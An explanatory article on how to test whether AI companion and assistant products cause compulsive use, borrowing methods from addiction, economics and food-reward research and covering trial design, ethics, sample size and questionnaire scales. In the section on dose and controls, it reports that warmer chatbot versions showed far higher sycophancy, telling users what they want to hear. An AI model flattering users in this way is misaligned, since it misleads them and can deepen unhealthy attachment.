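# Testing whether AI products cause compulsive use, with measures from addiction and food-reward research

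## What compulsive use means and where its measures come from

Compulsive use of an artificial intelligence (AI) product is use that continues against the person's own intentions or despite harm to them. The concern applies to both companion products, sold for friendship, romance or role-play, and assistant products such as ChatGPT, which people use mainly for tasks and information. Researchers who study drugs, gambling and food have long measured how strongly a substance or activity drives people to keep returning to it. They ask people how much they crave it and would pay for it, and they observe what happens when people try to cut down or lose access. Testers can apply these methods to AI products, but the fields that developed the methods define addiction differently, so a result that counts as evidence under one definition may be weak evidence under another.

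### Three definitions of addiction

Psychiatrists define addiction by its effects on a person's life. DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, recognises one behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a substance: gambling disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* list nine signs:

- needing to stake more money for the same excitement
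- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed efforts to control or stop gambling
- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning another day to win back losses
- lying about the extent of it
- endangering or losing a relationship, job or educational opportunity
- relying on other people for money

A diagnosis requires at least four of these signs within 12 months and clinically significant impairment or distress. The clinician must also rule out a manic episode as the better explanation. Because any four signs are enough to meet the threshold, two people can both qualify with no signs in common, and someone who has never tried to stop can also qualify.

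The World Health Organization (WHO) also recognises gaming disorder, in ICD-11, its international classification of diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a pattern in which the player has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it displaces other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's functioning and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months. Under either manual, a clinician makes the diagnosis from one person's history over a long period. A four-week experiment with a chatbot could detect some of the signs but could not establish the disorder.

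Economists use a simpler definition. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) divide addiction into habit formation, where using more today raises future use, and self-control problems, where people use more than they had planned to. For example, a user might plan to spend 30 minutes an evening with a companion product but spend 50. The extra 20 minutes are the self-control problem. If every 10 extra minutes an evening this week add 2 minutes an evening next week, habit formation raises next week's use by 4 minutes an evening.

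Researchers test whether use meets this definition by observing behaviour. They can compare what people planned with what they did, reduce use for a while and see whether it stays lower, or offer a commitment device, which lets people restrict their own future behaviour. Using such methods, Allcott and colleagues attributed about a third of their participants' social media use to self-control problems. They point out that habit formation can be harmless because it may reflect learning. For example, someone who has become good at programming with an assistant will use it more next month. They also argue that the two parts of their definition map closely onto the DSM-5 account of gambling disorder. The match is looser than that, because the economic definition doesn't require impairment. It would count a person who exceeds their planned use by ten minutes a day as having a measurable self-control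 problem, even though they have no disorder.

The neuroscientific definition depends on the difference between wanting, the motivation to seek something, and liking, the pleasure it gives. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory they first proposed in 1993. Most researchers then believed that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, the distress or bodily symptoms that appear when regular use stops. That account did not explain why nicotine is addictive though it gives little pleasure, why cocaine is addictive though it causes only weak withdrawal, or why people relapse months after withdrawal has passed.

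Their alternative, incentive sensitisation, has three steps. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent drug use makes the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system more reactive, especially to cues they associate with the drug. The change then lasts for months or years after they stop. Because this system produces wanting but not liking, the urge to take the drug grows while the pleasure stays level or declines.

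The third step rests partly on experiments with rats. Animals that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate or pursued any other reward, but they still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In people, the clearest support that Robinson and Berridge cite is a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Under this definition, a tester needs to measure both wanting and liking repeatedly. Self-reports may not be enough, because in one experiment cocaine users pressed a button for a very low dose more often than a button for salt water while insisting that both delivered placebo.

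Usage logs have the opposite weakness: they can show an AI company that people keep coming back, but not whether they enjoy the product as much as they did. Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) had the same problem with video-game records. In *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, they trained a neural network on such records to estimate something like wanting from how long and how intensely people went on to play. They set liking aside because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory.

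It is less certain how far the theory extends beyond drugs. Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people become sensitised to gambling or another activity without any drug, and they cite brain-imaging studies in which compulsive gamblers react unusually strongly to gambling cues. They also cite patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of these patients may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. These cases are good evidence that dopamine can drive a behavioural addiction, but they don't establish that an app could cause one, because a medicine stimulated these patients' dopamine receptors.

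Some theorists deny that addiction is ever compulsive, because addicted people respond to incentives and often choose when to use. Robinson and Berridge reply that addiction can involve a motivational compulsion, an urge that a person may resist many times but eventually gives in to. If they are right, a user who cuts back when a chatbot's price rises may still be using it compulsively.

### What research on food adds

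Food is legal and useful, and nobody can give it up, so researchers who study it cannot treat a strong appetite as a symptom or abstinence as the cure. They have had to find other ways to tell appetite from compulsion. Two cases that Robinson and Berridge describe suggest that one difference may be whether the wanting persists after the need has been met. Starving people obsess about food, dream of it and find it nearly irresistible, but this intense wanting is a response to a real need. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, crave food constantly although they are obese, and their brains react strongly to the sight of it even after a meal.

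Tests of assistant products face the same difficulty, because a useful tool can lead a programmer with a deadline to pay a good deal for access, return to it dozens of times a day and feel irritated when it goes down. Use that continues after the task is finished, or after the person meant to stop, is better evidence of compulsion. Even then, the cause may not be the product. The patients in the leptin case eat the same food as everyone else, and their excessive wanting comes from their own biology. Similarly, some of a companion product's heaviest users may use it compulsively because of a vulnerability they already had.

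### The components model and heavy use

Many questionnaires on behavioural addiction follow a checklist by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (Griffiths, 2013) counts any behaviour that has all six of the components below as an addiction. *A critical review of “Internet addiction” criteria with suggestions for the future* notes that the components originated in gambling research, which is why they resemble the signs of gambling disorder.

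| Component | Meaning in Griffiths's model | Closest DSM-5 sign of gambling disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour | Preoccupation |
| Mood modification | The activity brings a "buzz", or a sense of escape or numbness | Gambling when distressed |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of the activity for the same effect | Larger stakes for the same excitement |
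| Withdrawal | Unpleasant feelings or bodily effects follow when the person cannot take part | Restlessness or irritability when cutting down |
| Conflict | The activity causes trouble with other people, with other activities or within the person | Endangered or lost relationship, job or education |
| Relapse | The person returns to earlier excessive patterns after a period of control | Repeated failed efforts to stop |

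Griffiths does not list loss of control separately. He places it under conflict, because some workaholics plan their work carefully, love it and never try to do less, though he concedes that they might fail if they tried. This matters for companion products, where a contented user might neglect a marriage for a chatbot and have no wish to stop. An economist would find no broken intention, but the user could still count as addicted under Griffiths's model. The use is also compulsive in the sense of continuing despite harm.

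A more damaging criticism is that the model mixes enthusiasm with addiction. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,761 adolescents in Spain, who completed two popular social media scales and questionnaires on mood and well-being. Two factors fitted the answers better than one. Salience and tolerance made up one factor, and higher scores on it went with less depression, anxiety and loneliness and with more life satisfaction. Mood modification, withdrawal, conflict and relapse made up the other, which had the opposite associations. A survey taken at a single time cannot establish that preoccupation is harmless, but these results give a reason to distrust any total that adds all six components together, as several chatbot addiction scales do.

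The case against counting hours is even stronger. The American Psychiatric Association's public guide, *Technology Addictions*, states that no specific number of hours is problematic. In its example, there may be nothing to worry about if a child who plays games for two or three hours a night also gets good grades, plays sport and sees friends, whereas another child's grades may slip on the same hours. None of the definitions depends on time spent. A psychiatrist looks for impairment, and an economist looks for use beyond what the person planned, so planning six hours and using six would not count. Under incentive sensitisation, frequent use that the person enjoys as much as ever is not evidence that wanting has grown without liking. In the components model, hours matter mainly for tolerance, and only if the person needs more of them to get the same effect.

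### Reliability and construct validity

A useful measure of compulsive use needs both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the consistency of its results. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms three times in a row for the same person is reliable, even if the person weighs 67. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Shoe size would not be a valid measure of reading ability among schoolchildren, even though it would give very consistent results and correlate with reading, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

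The two social media scales in the Spanish study scored 0.86 and 0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability that approaches 1 when a person's answers to the different questions rise and fall together. Despite these high scores, the same answers suggested that each scale was combining two different things into one total.

This problem is acute in research on AI. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found that researchers often measured a different concept from the one they named. Some studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished between them. One study meant to examine reliance actually examined emotional bonding. A high score on a questionnaire with "addiction" in its title may therefore mean that someone is fond of a chatbot or uses it for a lot of homework.

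### Diagnosing a user and testing a product

Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5-TR, the current version of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, contains any disorder of chatbot use (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*). The association has proposed overhauling its manual but has set no timeline (Becker's Behavioral Health, *APA unveils plan to digitize and overhaul DSM*).

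The research does not yet make a strong case for recognising a distinct behavioural addiction to AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The studies did not establish such an addiction, and the reviewers caution that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. Their set of studies was small and, by their own account, not exhaustive. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) instead propose treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations.

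Researchers can test whether a product causes compulsive use without first settling the diagnostic question. A diagnosis describes one person's condition, whatever its cause, while a product test compares what happens to similar people who receive different products or different versions of one. Suppose researchers randomly give 1,000 adults a companion product that sends messages asking them to come back, and give another 1,000 the same product without the messages. After a month, the first group exceeds its own intended time by an average of 25 minutes a day and the second by 10. The messages have then caused an average of 15 minutes a day of unintended use, even if a psychiatrist would find ten people with a disorder in each group. Abuse-liability testing, which estimates how likely people are to misuse a drug or tobacco product, also compares that product with a placebo and with a product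 already known to be addictive.

Courts have also begun to treat the questions separately. Allcott and colleagues report that Meta and Google were found liable in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms, although *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026) notes that social media addiction is in neither manual.

The opposite mistake is to blame a product for troubles that its users already had. If a survey found that 8% of a companion product's subscribers reported failed attempts to quit some online activity, against 2% of other adults, the product might have caused the difference, or people who already struggled with such habits might have been more likely to subscribe. Vasiliu notes that current diagnostic methods often cannot distinguish problematic internet use that stems from depression, anxiety or trauma from use that is the primary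 disorder. Product testers can avoid this problem with random assignment, because both groups then start, on average, with the same mix of lonely, anxious and contented people.

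## Designing a test of the product

Before measuring anything, a tester has to decide which version of the product to give people, what to compare it with, how long people will use it and who will take part. Drug researchers give people fixed doses and ask them to rate how much they like each one. Food researchers let people eat as much as they want and weigh the food eaten. A tester can borrow from both methods, although some parts don't work well for AI products.

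### The human abuse-potential study

The human abuse-potential study is a standard form of abuse-liability testing for new medicines. In its guidance *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends recruiting experienced recreational users of similar drugs, typically aged 18 to 55. It advises against using newcomers because nobody has shown that they can judge a drug's potential for abuse accurately. Researchers exclude anyone who is dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, and anyone in treatment or recovery. The study then has three steps:

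1. **Qualification.** Each person takes a placebo and a positive control, which is a drug already known to be addictive, usually without knowing which is which. They rate "drug liking" from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Only people who rate the placebo between 40 and 60, and the positive control outside that range and at least 15 points away from the placebo, go on.
2. **Treatment.** In random order, each person takes the placebo, the positive control at one or two strengths, and the new drug at three or more, often including two to three times the highest medical dose. Neither they nor the staff know which is which. The gap between sessions is long enough for the drug to leave the body.
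3. **Rating.** People rate their liking repeatedly during each session, and the main result is the peak. Later, they also rate whether they would take the drug again.

The researchers make three comparisons and set a margin for each in advance. Suppose the average peak rating is 52 for the placebo, 82 for the positive control and 64 for the new drug. The positive control scores 30 points above the placebo, more than the required 15, so the study was able to detect an addictive drug. The new drug scores 18 points below the positive control, more than the required 10, so people like it less. However, it scores 12 points above the placebo and needed to be within 11 to count as similar, so the researchers could not say that it has no abuse potential. In a real study, each difference would also have to meet its margin by more than chance variation.

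The FDA presumes that the new drug is as open to abuse as the positive control until the data show otherwise. Without such a rule for AI, a company that tested a companion product on 40 people and found no significant difference from a plainer version might announce that the product was safe. Under the FDA's rule, that result would not show safety, because a trial that small could not rule out a large difference.

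Drug studies can be small because each person tries every dose and the effects are strong. *Identification of Optimal Measures of Human Abuse Potential* (Shram, Levy-Cooperman and colleagues, 2020) pooled 19 of them, with a total of 570 participants, an average of 30 per study. The main weakness of this design for testing AI products is that the primary rating measures liking after a single dose. If Robinson and Berridge are right that wanting can grow while liking does not, a product could score modestly on liking and still cause compulsive use after a month.

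### The free-access feeding trial

Feeding trials measure behaviour directly. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) housed 20 adults of stable weight in a research ward for four weeks. Participants ate ultra-processed food and unprocessed food for two weeks each, in random order. According to a later reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, they ate alone and received portions containing twice their estimated energy needs, and staff weighed all the food to the nearest 0.1 grams before and after each meal.

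People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a comparison diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other, but they rated the two as equally pleasant and familiar, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*. A study that relied on liking ratings would have missed the differences in intake and weight.

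The cause of the extra eating is less clear. Hall's team matched the diets for calories, total sugar and fibre, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that the diets still differed in added sugar, insoluble fibre and saturated fat. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) argues that such differences make it impossible to isolate processing as the cause.

Louie also reviews the later trials. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate 813.5 kilocalories a day more during a week of ultra-processed food, but that diet also contained less fibre. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 55 adults in England ate each diet for eight weeks, both designed to follow official healthy-eating advice. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food.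 A Danish trial of 43 men set calorie levels in advance, so it provides little evidence about how much people choose to eat. The later results are in the same direction as Hall's, but the size of the effect seems to depend on which foods the researchers chose and where people ate them.

A better way to find a cause is to change one feature at a time. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, researchers compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one designed to be eaten quickly and the other slowly. An equivalent AI test would give two groups the same model with no message limit, change one feature for one group, and log how much each group uses the model. Participants should receive the same payment however much they use it.

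AI researchers have more often fixed the amount of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The fixed schedule gave everyone similar exposure, as in a drug study, but it could not show whether a warmer chatbot makes people stay longer than they meant to.

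When participants have free access to a chatbot, their minutes of use don't show whether they are using it too much, because people may use a better product more for good reasons. Hall's team could use body weight to check whether people were eating more than they needed, which is the only case Louie would call "overeating", but minutes of chatbot use have no equivalent check. A tester therefore needs to ask participants beforehand how much they intend to use the product, and record what the extra time displaces, such as sleep.

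### Dose, placebo and positive control

| Element | In a drug study | In an AI test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Amount of the drug | Warmth, memory, notifications or reply style | Changing one feature may change others |
| Placebo | Capsule without the drug | The same model with the feature turned off, another activity, or no access | No version is truly inert |
| Positive control | Drug known to be addictive | Social media feed or mobile game | No AI product has an established addictive effect |
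| Blinding | Identical capsules | Each person sees one version and does not know how the others differ | People can read the replies |
| Washout | Time for the drug to leave the body | Separate groups for each version | Habits and memories persist |

A tester can vary the dose of an AI product in many ways, such as by sending no notifications, one a day or four a day, or by changing whether replies end with a question that invites another message. Kirk and colleagues used five levels of warmth, set with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People found moderately warm versions the most appealing and reacted less well to the warmest, a pattern that a comparison of only the coldest and warmest versions would not have shown.

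Testers can study two features at once without doubling the sample. For example, they can split 1,000 people into four groups of 250, one for each combination of notifications on or off and memory on or off. They can then use all 1,000 people to measure the effect of each feature, comparing the 500 who have it on with the 500 who have it off.

Versions of a model that differ in warmth may also differ in other ways, as unmatched diets do. When Kirk and colleagues ran standard tests on their warmth setting, the model's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. They tested a somewhat wider range than the trial used, but sycophancy clearly rose with warmth. If people become attached to the warm version, sycophancy may be partly responsible.

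Participants can also change their own dose, for example by asking a cold chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulations of such requests, chatbots that followed written style instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A tester who sets the dose with written instructions should check the transcripts to see whether the chatbot kept its assigned style.

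The right comparison depends on what the tester wants to know. Comparing a companion product with a plainer version of itself isolates the effect of the feature that was removed. Comparing it with no access captures the effect of having the product at all, including its novelty. Comparing it with an ordinary pastime, such as a puzzle app, would show whether the product is harder to put down than other entertainment. These comparisons can give different results, and a company could make its product look harmless by comparing it with something else that is compelling.

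Finding a positive control is harder because the FDA wants one with an established record of abuse, and no AI product has that. A social media feed is a reasonable substitute, since Allcott and colleagues found self-control problems among social media users. If people overrun their intended time on the feed no more than on the placebo, the trial could not detect compulsive use, and a reassuring result for the chatbot would mean little.

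### Blinding

Drug researchers carefully conceal doses. *The Blinded-Dose Purchase Task* (Berry, Naudé and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which participants received cocaine and methamphetamine in identical opaque capsules. In the alcohol experiment, every cup had an alcohol-soaked band around the straw, so the placebo smelled of alcohol too. Researchers can't conceal a chatbot's behavior in this way, because the treatment is the text that participants read. A person who notices that the bot is unusually affectionate, and has read news stories about chatbot addiction, may report more craving for that reason alone.

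Testers can partly conceal which version a person has by giving each person only one. People will still know that they are talking to an AI, but they will have nothing to compare it with. Testers can also conceal the main outcome, as Dicken and colleagues did when they kept participants from knowing that the trial was primarily about weight change. A mild version of the product may conceal the comparison better than a bare one. Trøstheim, Berey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing behavioural economic demand for morphine after an acute dose*, used a very low dose of morphine instead of a pure placebo because they had told participants to expect two different doses. At the end, testers can ask people to guess which version they had and check whether the results depend on the guess.

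### How long exposure must last

A single session mostly measures first impressions. At the first session, Kirk's participants rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A one-day test would have overstated the product's lasting appeal and missed any attachment that took weeks to form.

Four weeks is a defensible minimum length for a trial. The FDA recommends giving animals a drug for at least that long before testing for withdrawal, then observing them daily for at least seven days. Kirk's trial also lasted four weeks, and *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that feeding trials last between two days and eight weeks. These periods are all much shorter than the 12 months that a diagnosis covers, so such trials can detect only the early development of compulsive use.

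Longer exposure makes it difficult to give everyone every version in turn. A drug is almost gone after five half-lives, when about 3% remains, but a person who has spent a month confiding in a companion product will still remember it when the next version arrives, and may still have the habit of opening the app at bedtime. Hall's trial had no washout period between diets. For AI products, it is usually safer to assign each version to a separate group, although this requires many more people. The tester should also freeze the model for the duration of the trial, because an update halfway through would change what everyone is exposed to.

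### Whom to recruit

New users are the best group for testing whether a product creates compulsive use, because they have no habit at the start. The FDA prefers experienced drug users, who are suited to judging a dose but not to showing how a habit begins. Heavy users can help show what sustains unintended use. If a tester randomly turns off notifications for half of them and that half's unintended use falls relative to the other half's, notifications were helping to sustain it.

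A sample that represents the general population will contain few heavy users. About 80 of Kirk's participants (4%) used AI daily for companionship or emotional support before the trial, too few to compare across five levels of warmth. A test of a companion product needs to recruit daily users deliberately.

Vulnerable people may react quite differently from the average. After a high dose of morphine, Trøstheim's participants with severe childhood trauma rated their desire for more at 40 out of 100 on average, while those without trauma rated it at 7. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. An average across all users could hide such effects, so testers should decide in advance which groups to analyse separately and recruit enough people in each.

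People may also leave one group more often than another. Louie reports that in Dicken's trial, nobody withdrew while eating ultra-processed food, but 18% withdrew during the minimally processed periods. If bored users abandon a plain chatbot, the remaining users will be the keenest, and the plain version will look more compelling than it is. Testers should follow up with everyone they assigned, including those who stop using the product. The difference in dropout is also evidence of how strongly each version keeps people using it.

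### Ethics and minors

Drug studies usually give a few doses, under medical supervision, to people who already use similar drugs, and do not try to make anyone addicted. A month-long trial in new users is harder to justify because it aims to find out whether compulsive use develops. Kirk and colleagues estimated that warm versions of the AI produced one additional case of a risk profile, in which people like the AI less but want it more, for roughly every 20 people exposed. With about 800 people in the warm groups, the trial itself would have caused about 40 additional cases. The profile is not a disorder, but this estimate shows that participants in such a trial face a real risk.

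The study's safeguards included informed consent, weekly debriefings, a button for reporting harm and, at the end, information about relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical problems. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who is growing attached to a chatbot may not see anything to report. A trial with free access should therefore also have stopping rules based on behaviour, such as use after 2 a.m. on several nights.

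Testers can reduce the risk further by removing features instead of adding them. They might recruit people who already use a companion product and randomly give half of them a version without memory or notifications. No participant then receives a more compelling product than the one they had already chosen. Testers still need to plan for the distress that losing a familiar feature can cause. This design also cannot show how the habit began. If a test requires new users, testers could give them only features already on the market.

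Minors are the hardest case. Drug studies usually exclude them, as did Kirk's trial. Exclusion protects minors from the risks of a trial, but it leaves many real users untested, and results from adults may not apply to them. Stanford University (2026) reports that almost a third of US teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of reaching out to other people. Still, deliberately giving a 14-year-old a more compelling chatbot to see whether compulsive use follows would be very hard to defend. A reasonable compromise is to allow only trials that reduce exposure, such as an evening cut-off or fewer notifications, with a parent's consent and the teenager's own agreement.

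### Why surveys of users cannot show cause

A survey of existing users can show what problems they have, but not whether the product caused them. People who already struggle with compulsive use may be more likely to subscribe and to stay. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion product, and 100 of them already tend to use apps compulsively. Six months later, 80 of those 100 remain, along with 120 of the other 900. A survey of current users would find that 40% use it compulsively, even if the product had changed nobody's habits.

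Samples from online communities are also self-selected. Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum about AI companions and found emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5% of them. The rate among users could be higher or lower, because people in distress may post more or may leave the forum.

Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured. Nutrition researchers have the same problem. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* notes that people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may also smoke more, exercise less and earn less, and that no adjustment is guaranteed to remove such differences.

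A study that follows users over time also needs a comparison group. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), withdrawal-related dependence rose by about 18% in the group that used AI actively. But the sense of failing to cut down also rose by about 18% in the comparison group, which kept to its baseline use, and did not rise among the active users. A researcher who followed only one group could have drawn a simple conclusion about AI and dependence that depended on which group it was.

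### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect an effect close to the one Kirk and colleagues estimated: a rise in the risk profile from 20.6% of users with a plain version to 24.9% with a warm one. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five, and a two-sided 5% test, which would raise a false alarm in one direction or the other one time in twenty. The number of people needed in each group is

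n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.960 comes from the 5% test and 0.842 from the 80% power. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The first term is 2.802² = 7.85.
2. The second is 0.206 × 0.794 + 0.249 × 0.751 = 0.3506.
3. The squared difference is 0.043² = 0.001849.
4. The result is 7.85 × 0.3506 ÷ 0.001849, or about 1,490.

The required sample size is sensitive to rounding. If the difference is 4.33 percentage points instead of 4.30, the sample size falls to about 1,470 participants per group, or 2,940 in all. If 9% of participants drop out, as in Kirk's trial, the tester must recruit about 1,610 per group to finish with 1,470.

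Kirk's trial had about 800 people on each side of this comparison and used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. With a two-sided test, a trial of that size would miss a real effect this large almost half the time. A null result from a smaller trial would be even weaker evidence of safety.

Rarer outcomes need far larger trials. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI companions, users treated the AI as uniquely responsible for meeting their needs in only 6.9% of transcripts. The table uses that figure and two lower, illustrative ones as starting rates.

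| Rate with the plain version | People per group to detect a rise of about a fifth | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 1,490 | 75 |
| 6.9% | 5,600 | 300 |
| 1% | 42,700 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 431,000 | 23,500 |

An independent laboratory could run the test in the first row of the table and perhaps the one in the second. Only a company with millions of users could detect a small rise in an outcome that affects one user in a thousand, such as a psychiatric emergency. It could turn off a feature for a randomly chosen group of users and compare their outcomes with those of users who still have it.

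Outside researchers can learn more from a smaller sample by measuring something that varies in everyone, such as minutes of unintended use. If unintended use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes a day, about 390 people per group are enough to detect an average difference of 10 minutes. The average might not reveal a few people whose use has become ruinous. For a similar reason, the FDA asks for a description of each abuse-related adverse event, including when it began, how long it lasted and how severe it was. An AI trial could do the same for every participant who comes to serious harm.

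## Questionnaires that score chatbot addiction

Most studies of compulsive AI use rely on a questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements about their own use, for example that they have tried and failed to cut down, and researchers add up or average the answers. A tester could give one to every trial participant each week at almost no cost. But the scores are harder to interpret, because many of the questions come from older scales for other technologies, and researchers have mostly checked the results against other questionnaires.

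### How researchers build a scale

Researchers typically adapt chatbot addiction scales from questionnaires about other products. Dagnino and colleagues traced AI scales to questionnaires on smartphones, social media, mobile apps and computers. One study of the companion chatbot Replika included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

In *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted a ten-item smartphone addiction scale. They replaced the references to smartphones with references to generative AI and changed several items to suit pupils' daily lives. They did not run a separate pilot or interview pupils about how they understood the questions. They then gave the scale to 19,484 pupils in Wenzhou, China, who had used generative AI.

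The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together. If pupils who report losing sleep also tend to report neglecting homework, the two questions probably belong to the same factor. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find the groups and confirmatory factor analysis to test whether a proposed grouping fits the answers. Wang and colleagues expected a single factor, but it fitted the answers to their ten questions poorly. They split the sample at random, used one half to choose two questions to drop, and tested the remaining eight on the other half. The shorter scale had a very high Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, but the evidence that one factor fitted was still mixed.

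Factor analysis can show that answers are correlated, but not why. Vasiliu warns that the reasoning becomes circular if researchers model their questions on an existing addiction, because a high score will then look like addiction whatever caused it. Dagnino and colleagues make the same criticism of scales that assume, without testing, that problematic AI use has the structure of gambling or gaming disorder.

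Some scales have been adapted more than once. Hu and colleagues adapted a social media addiction scale for conversational AI. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* describe a further rewording, which replaced "conversational AI" with "generative AI" in a six-item scale. The questions keep the same form, but a question about failing to cut down may mean something different for scrolling a feed, talking to a companion chatbot or finishing a report.

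### The main scales

| Scale | Origin of the questions | Items and answers | Factors | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder | 11 items, most likely scored 1–4 | One | 1,040 adults in Taiwan |
| LLM-D12 | The developers' own theory | 12 items, scored 1–6 | Two: instrumental and relationship dependency | 526 adults in the UK |
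| Generative AI Addiction Scale | Scales on internet, smartphone and gaming addiction, plus new items | 18 items, scored 1–5 | Four: salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment | 919 undergraduates |
| Problematic Use of Generative AI Scale | A short smartphone addiction scale | 8 items, scored 1–4 | One | 19,484 pupils in China |

**The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale** is based on internet gaming disorder, which DSM-5 lists as a condition for further study. Published descriptions of its scoring are inconsistent. Vasiliu describes four answers, scored from 1 to 4, but gives a total range of 11 to 55, which is impossible because the 11 items can add up to at most 44. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) also describes answers from 1 to 4 in its methods, but its abstract mentions a five-point format.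 The original scale therefore most likely has four answers and a range of 11 to 44. Researchers who use five answers get a range of 11 to 55.

Testers should report whether a questionnaire offered four or five answers per question, and avoid comparing raw totals between the two formats. Someone who answers 3 to all 11 questions scores 33 in either format. With four answers, this person agrees with every statement and is two-thirds of the way up the scale. With five, they are exactly halfway and may have meant that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

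Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) listed all 11 items in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* and used five answer options for each. Several items closely fit the definition of compulsive use, including opening the chatbot unintentionally, failing to reduce use, and losing sleep because of it. Others could also reflect enthusiasm, such as having lingering thoughts about the chatbot, spending more and more time on it, and using it to relieve anxiety.

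Because researchers average all the answers, an enthusiast can outscore someone whose use is compulsive. Suppose one person strongly agrees with the three items about enthusiasm and strongly disagrees with the other eight, for an average of (3 × 5 + 8 × 1) ÷ 11 = 2.09. Another person strongly agrees only that they have failed to cut down and that they are losing sleep, for an average of (2 × 5 + 9 × 1) ÷ 11 = 1.73. The second person scores lower despite reporting both failed control and harm. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the items on failed control and harm separately.

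**LLM-D12** measures dependency on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its developers, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), object to basing such a questionnaire on addiction symptoms because people may rely on these systems in useful or harmless ways. They wrote 26 new items and kept 12, six about relying on the model for decisions and mental work and six about treating it as a companion or a sentient being. Separating the two is useful for comparing an assistant product with a companion product. However, the developers state that dependency does not necessarily indicate dysfunction, so a high score on either half is not evidence of compulsive use.

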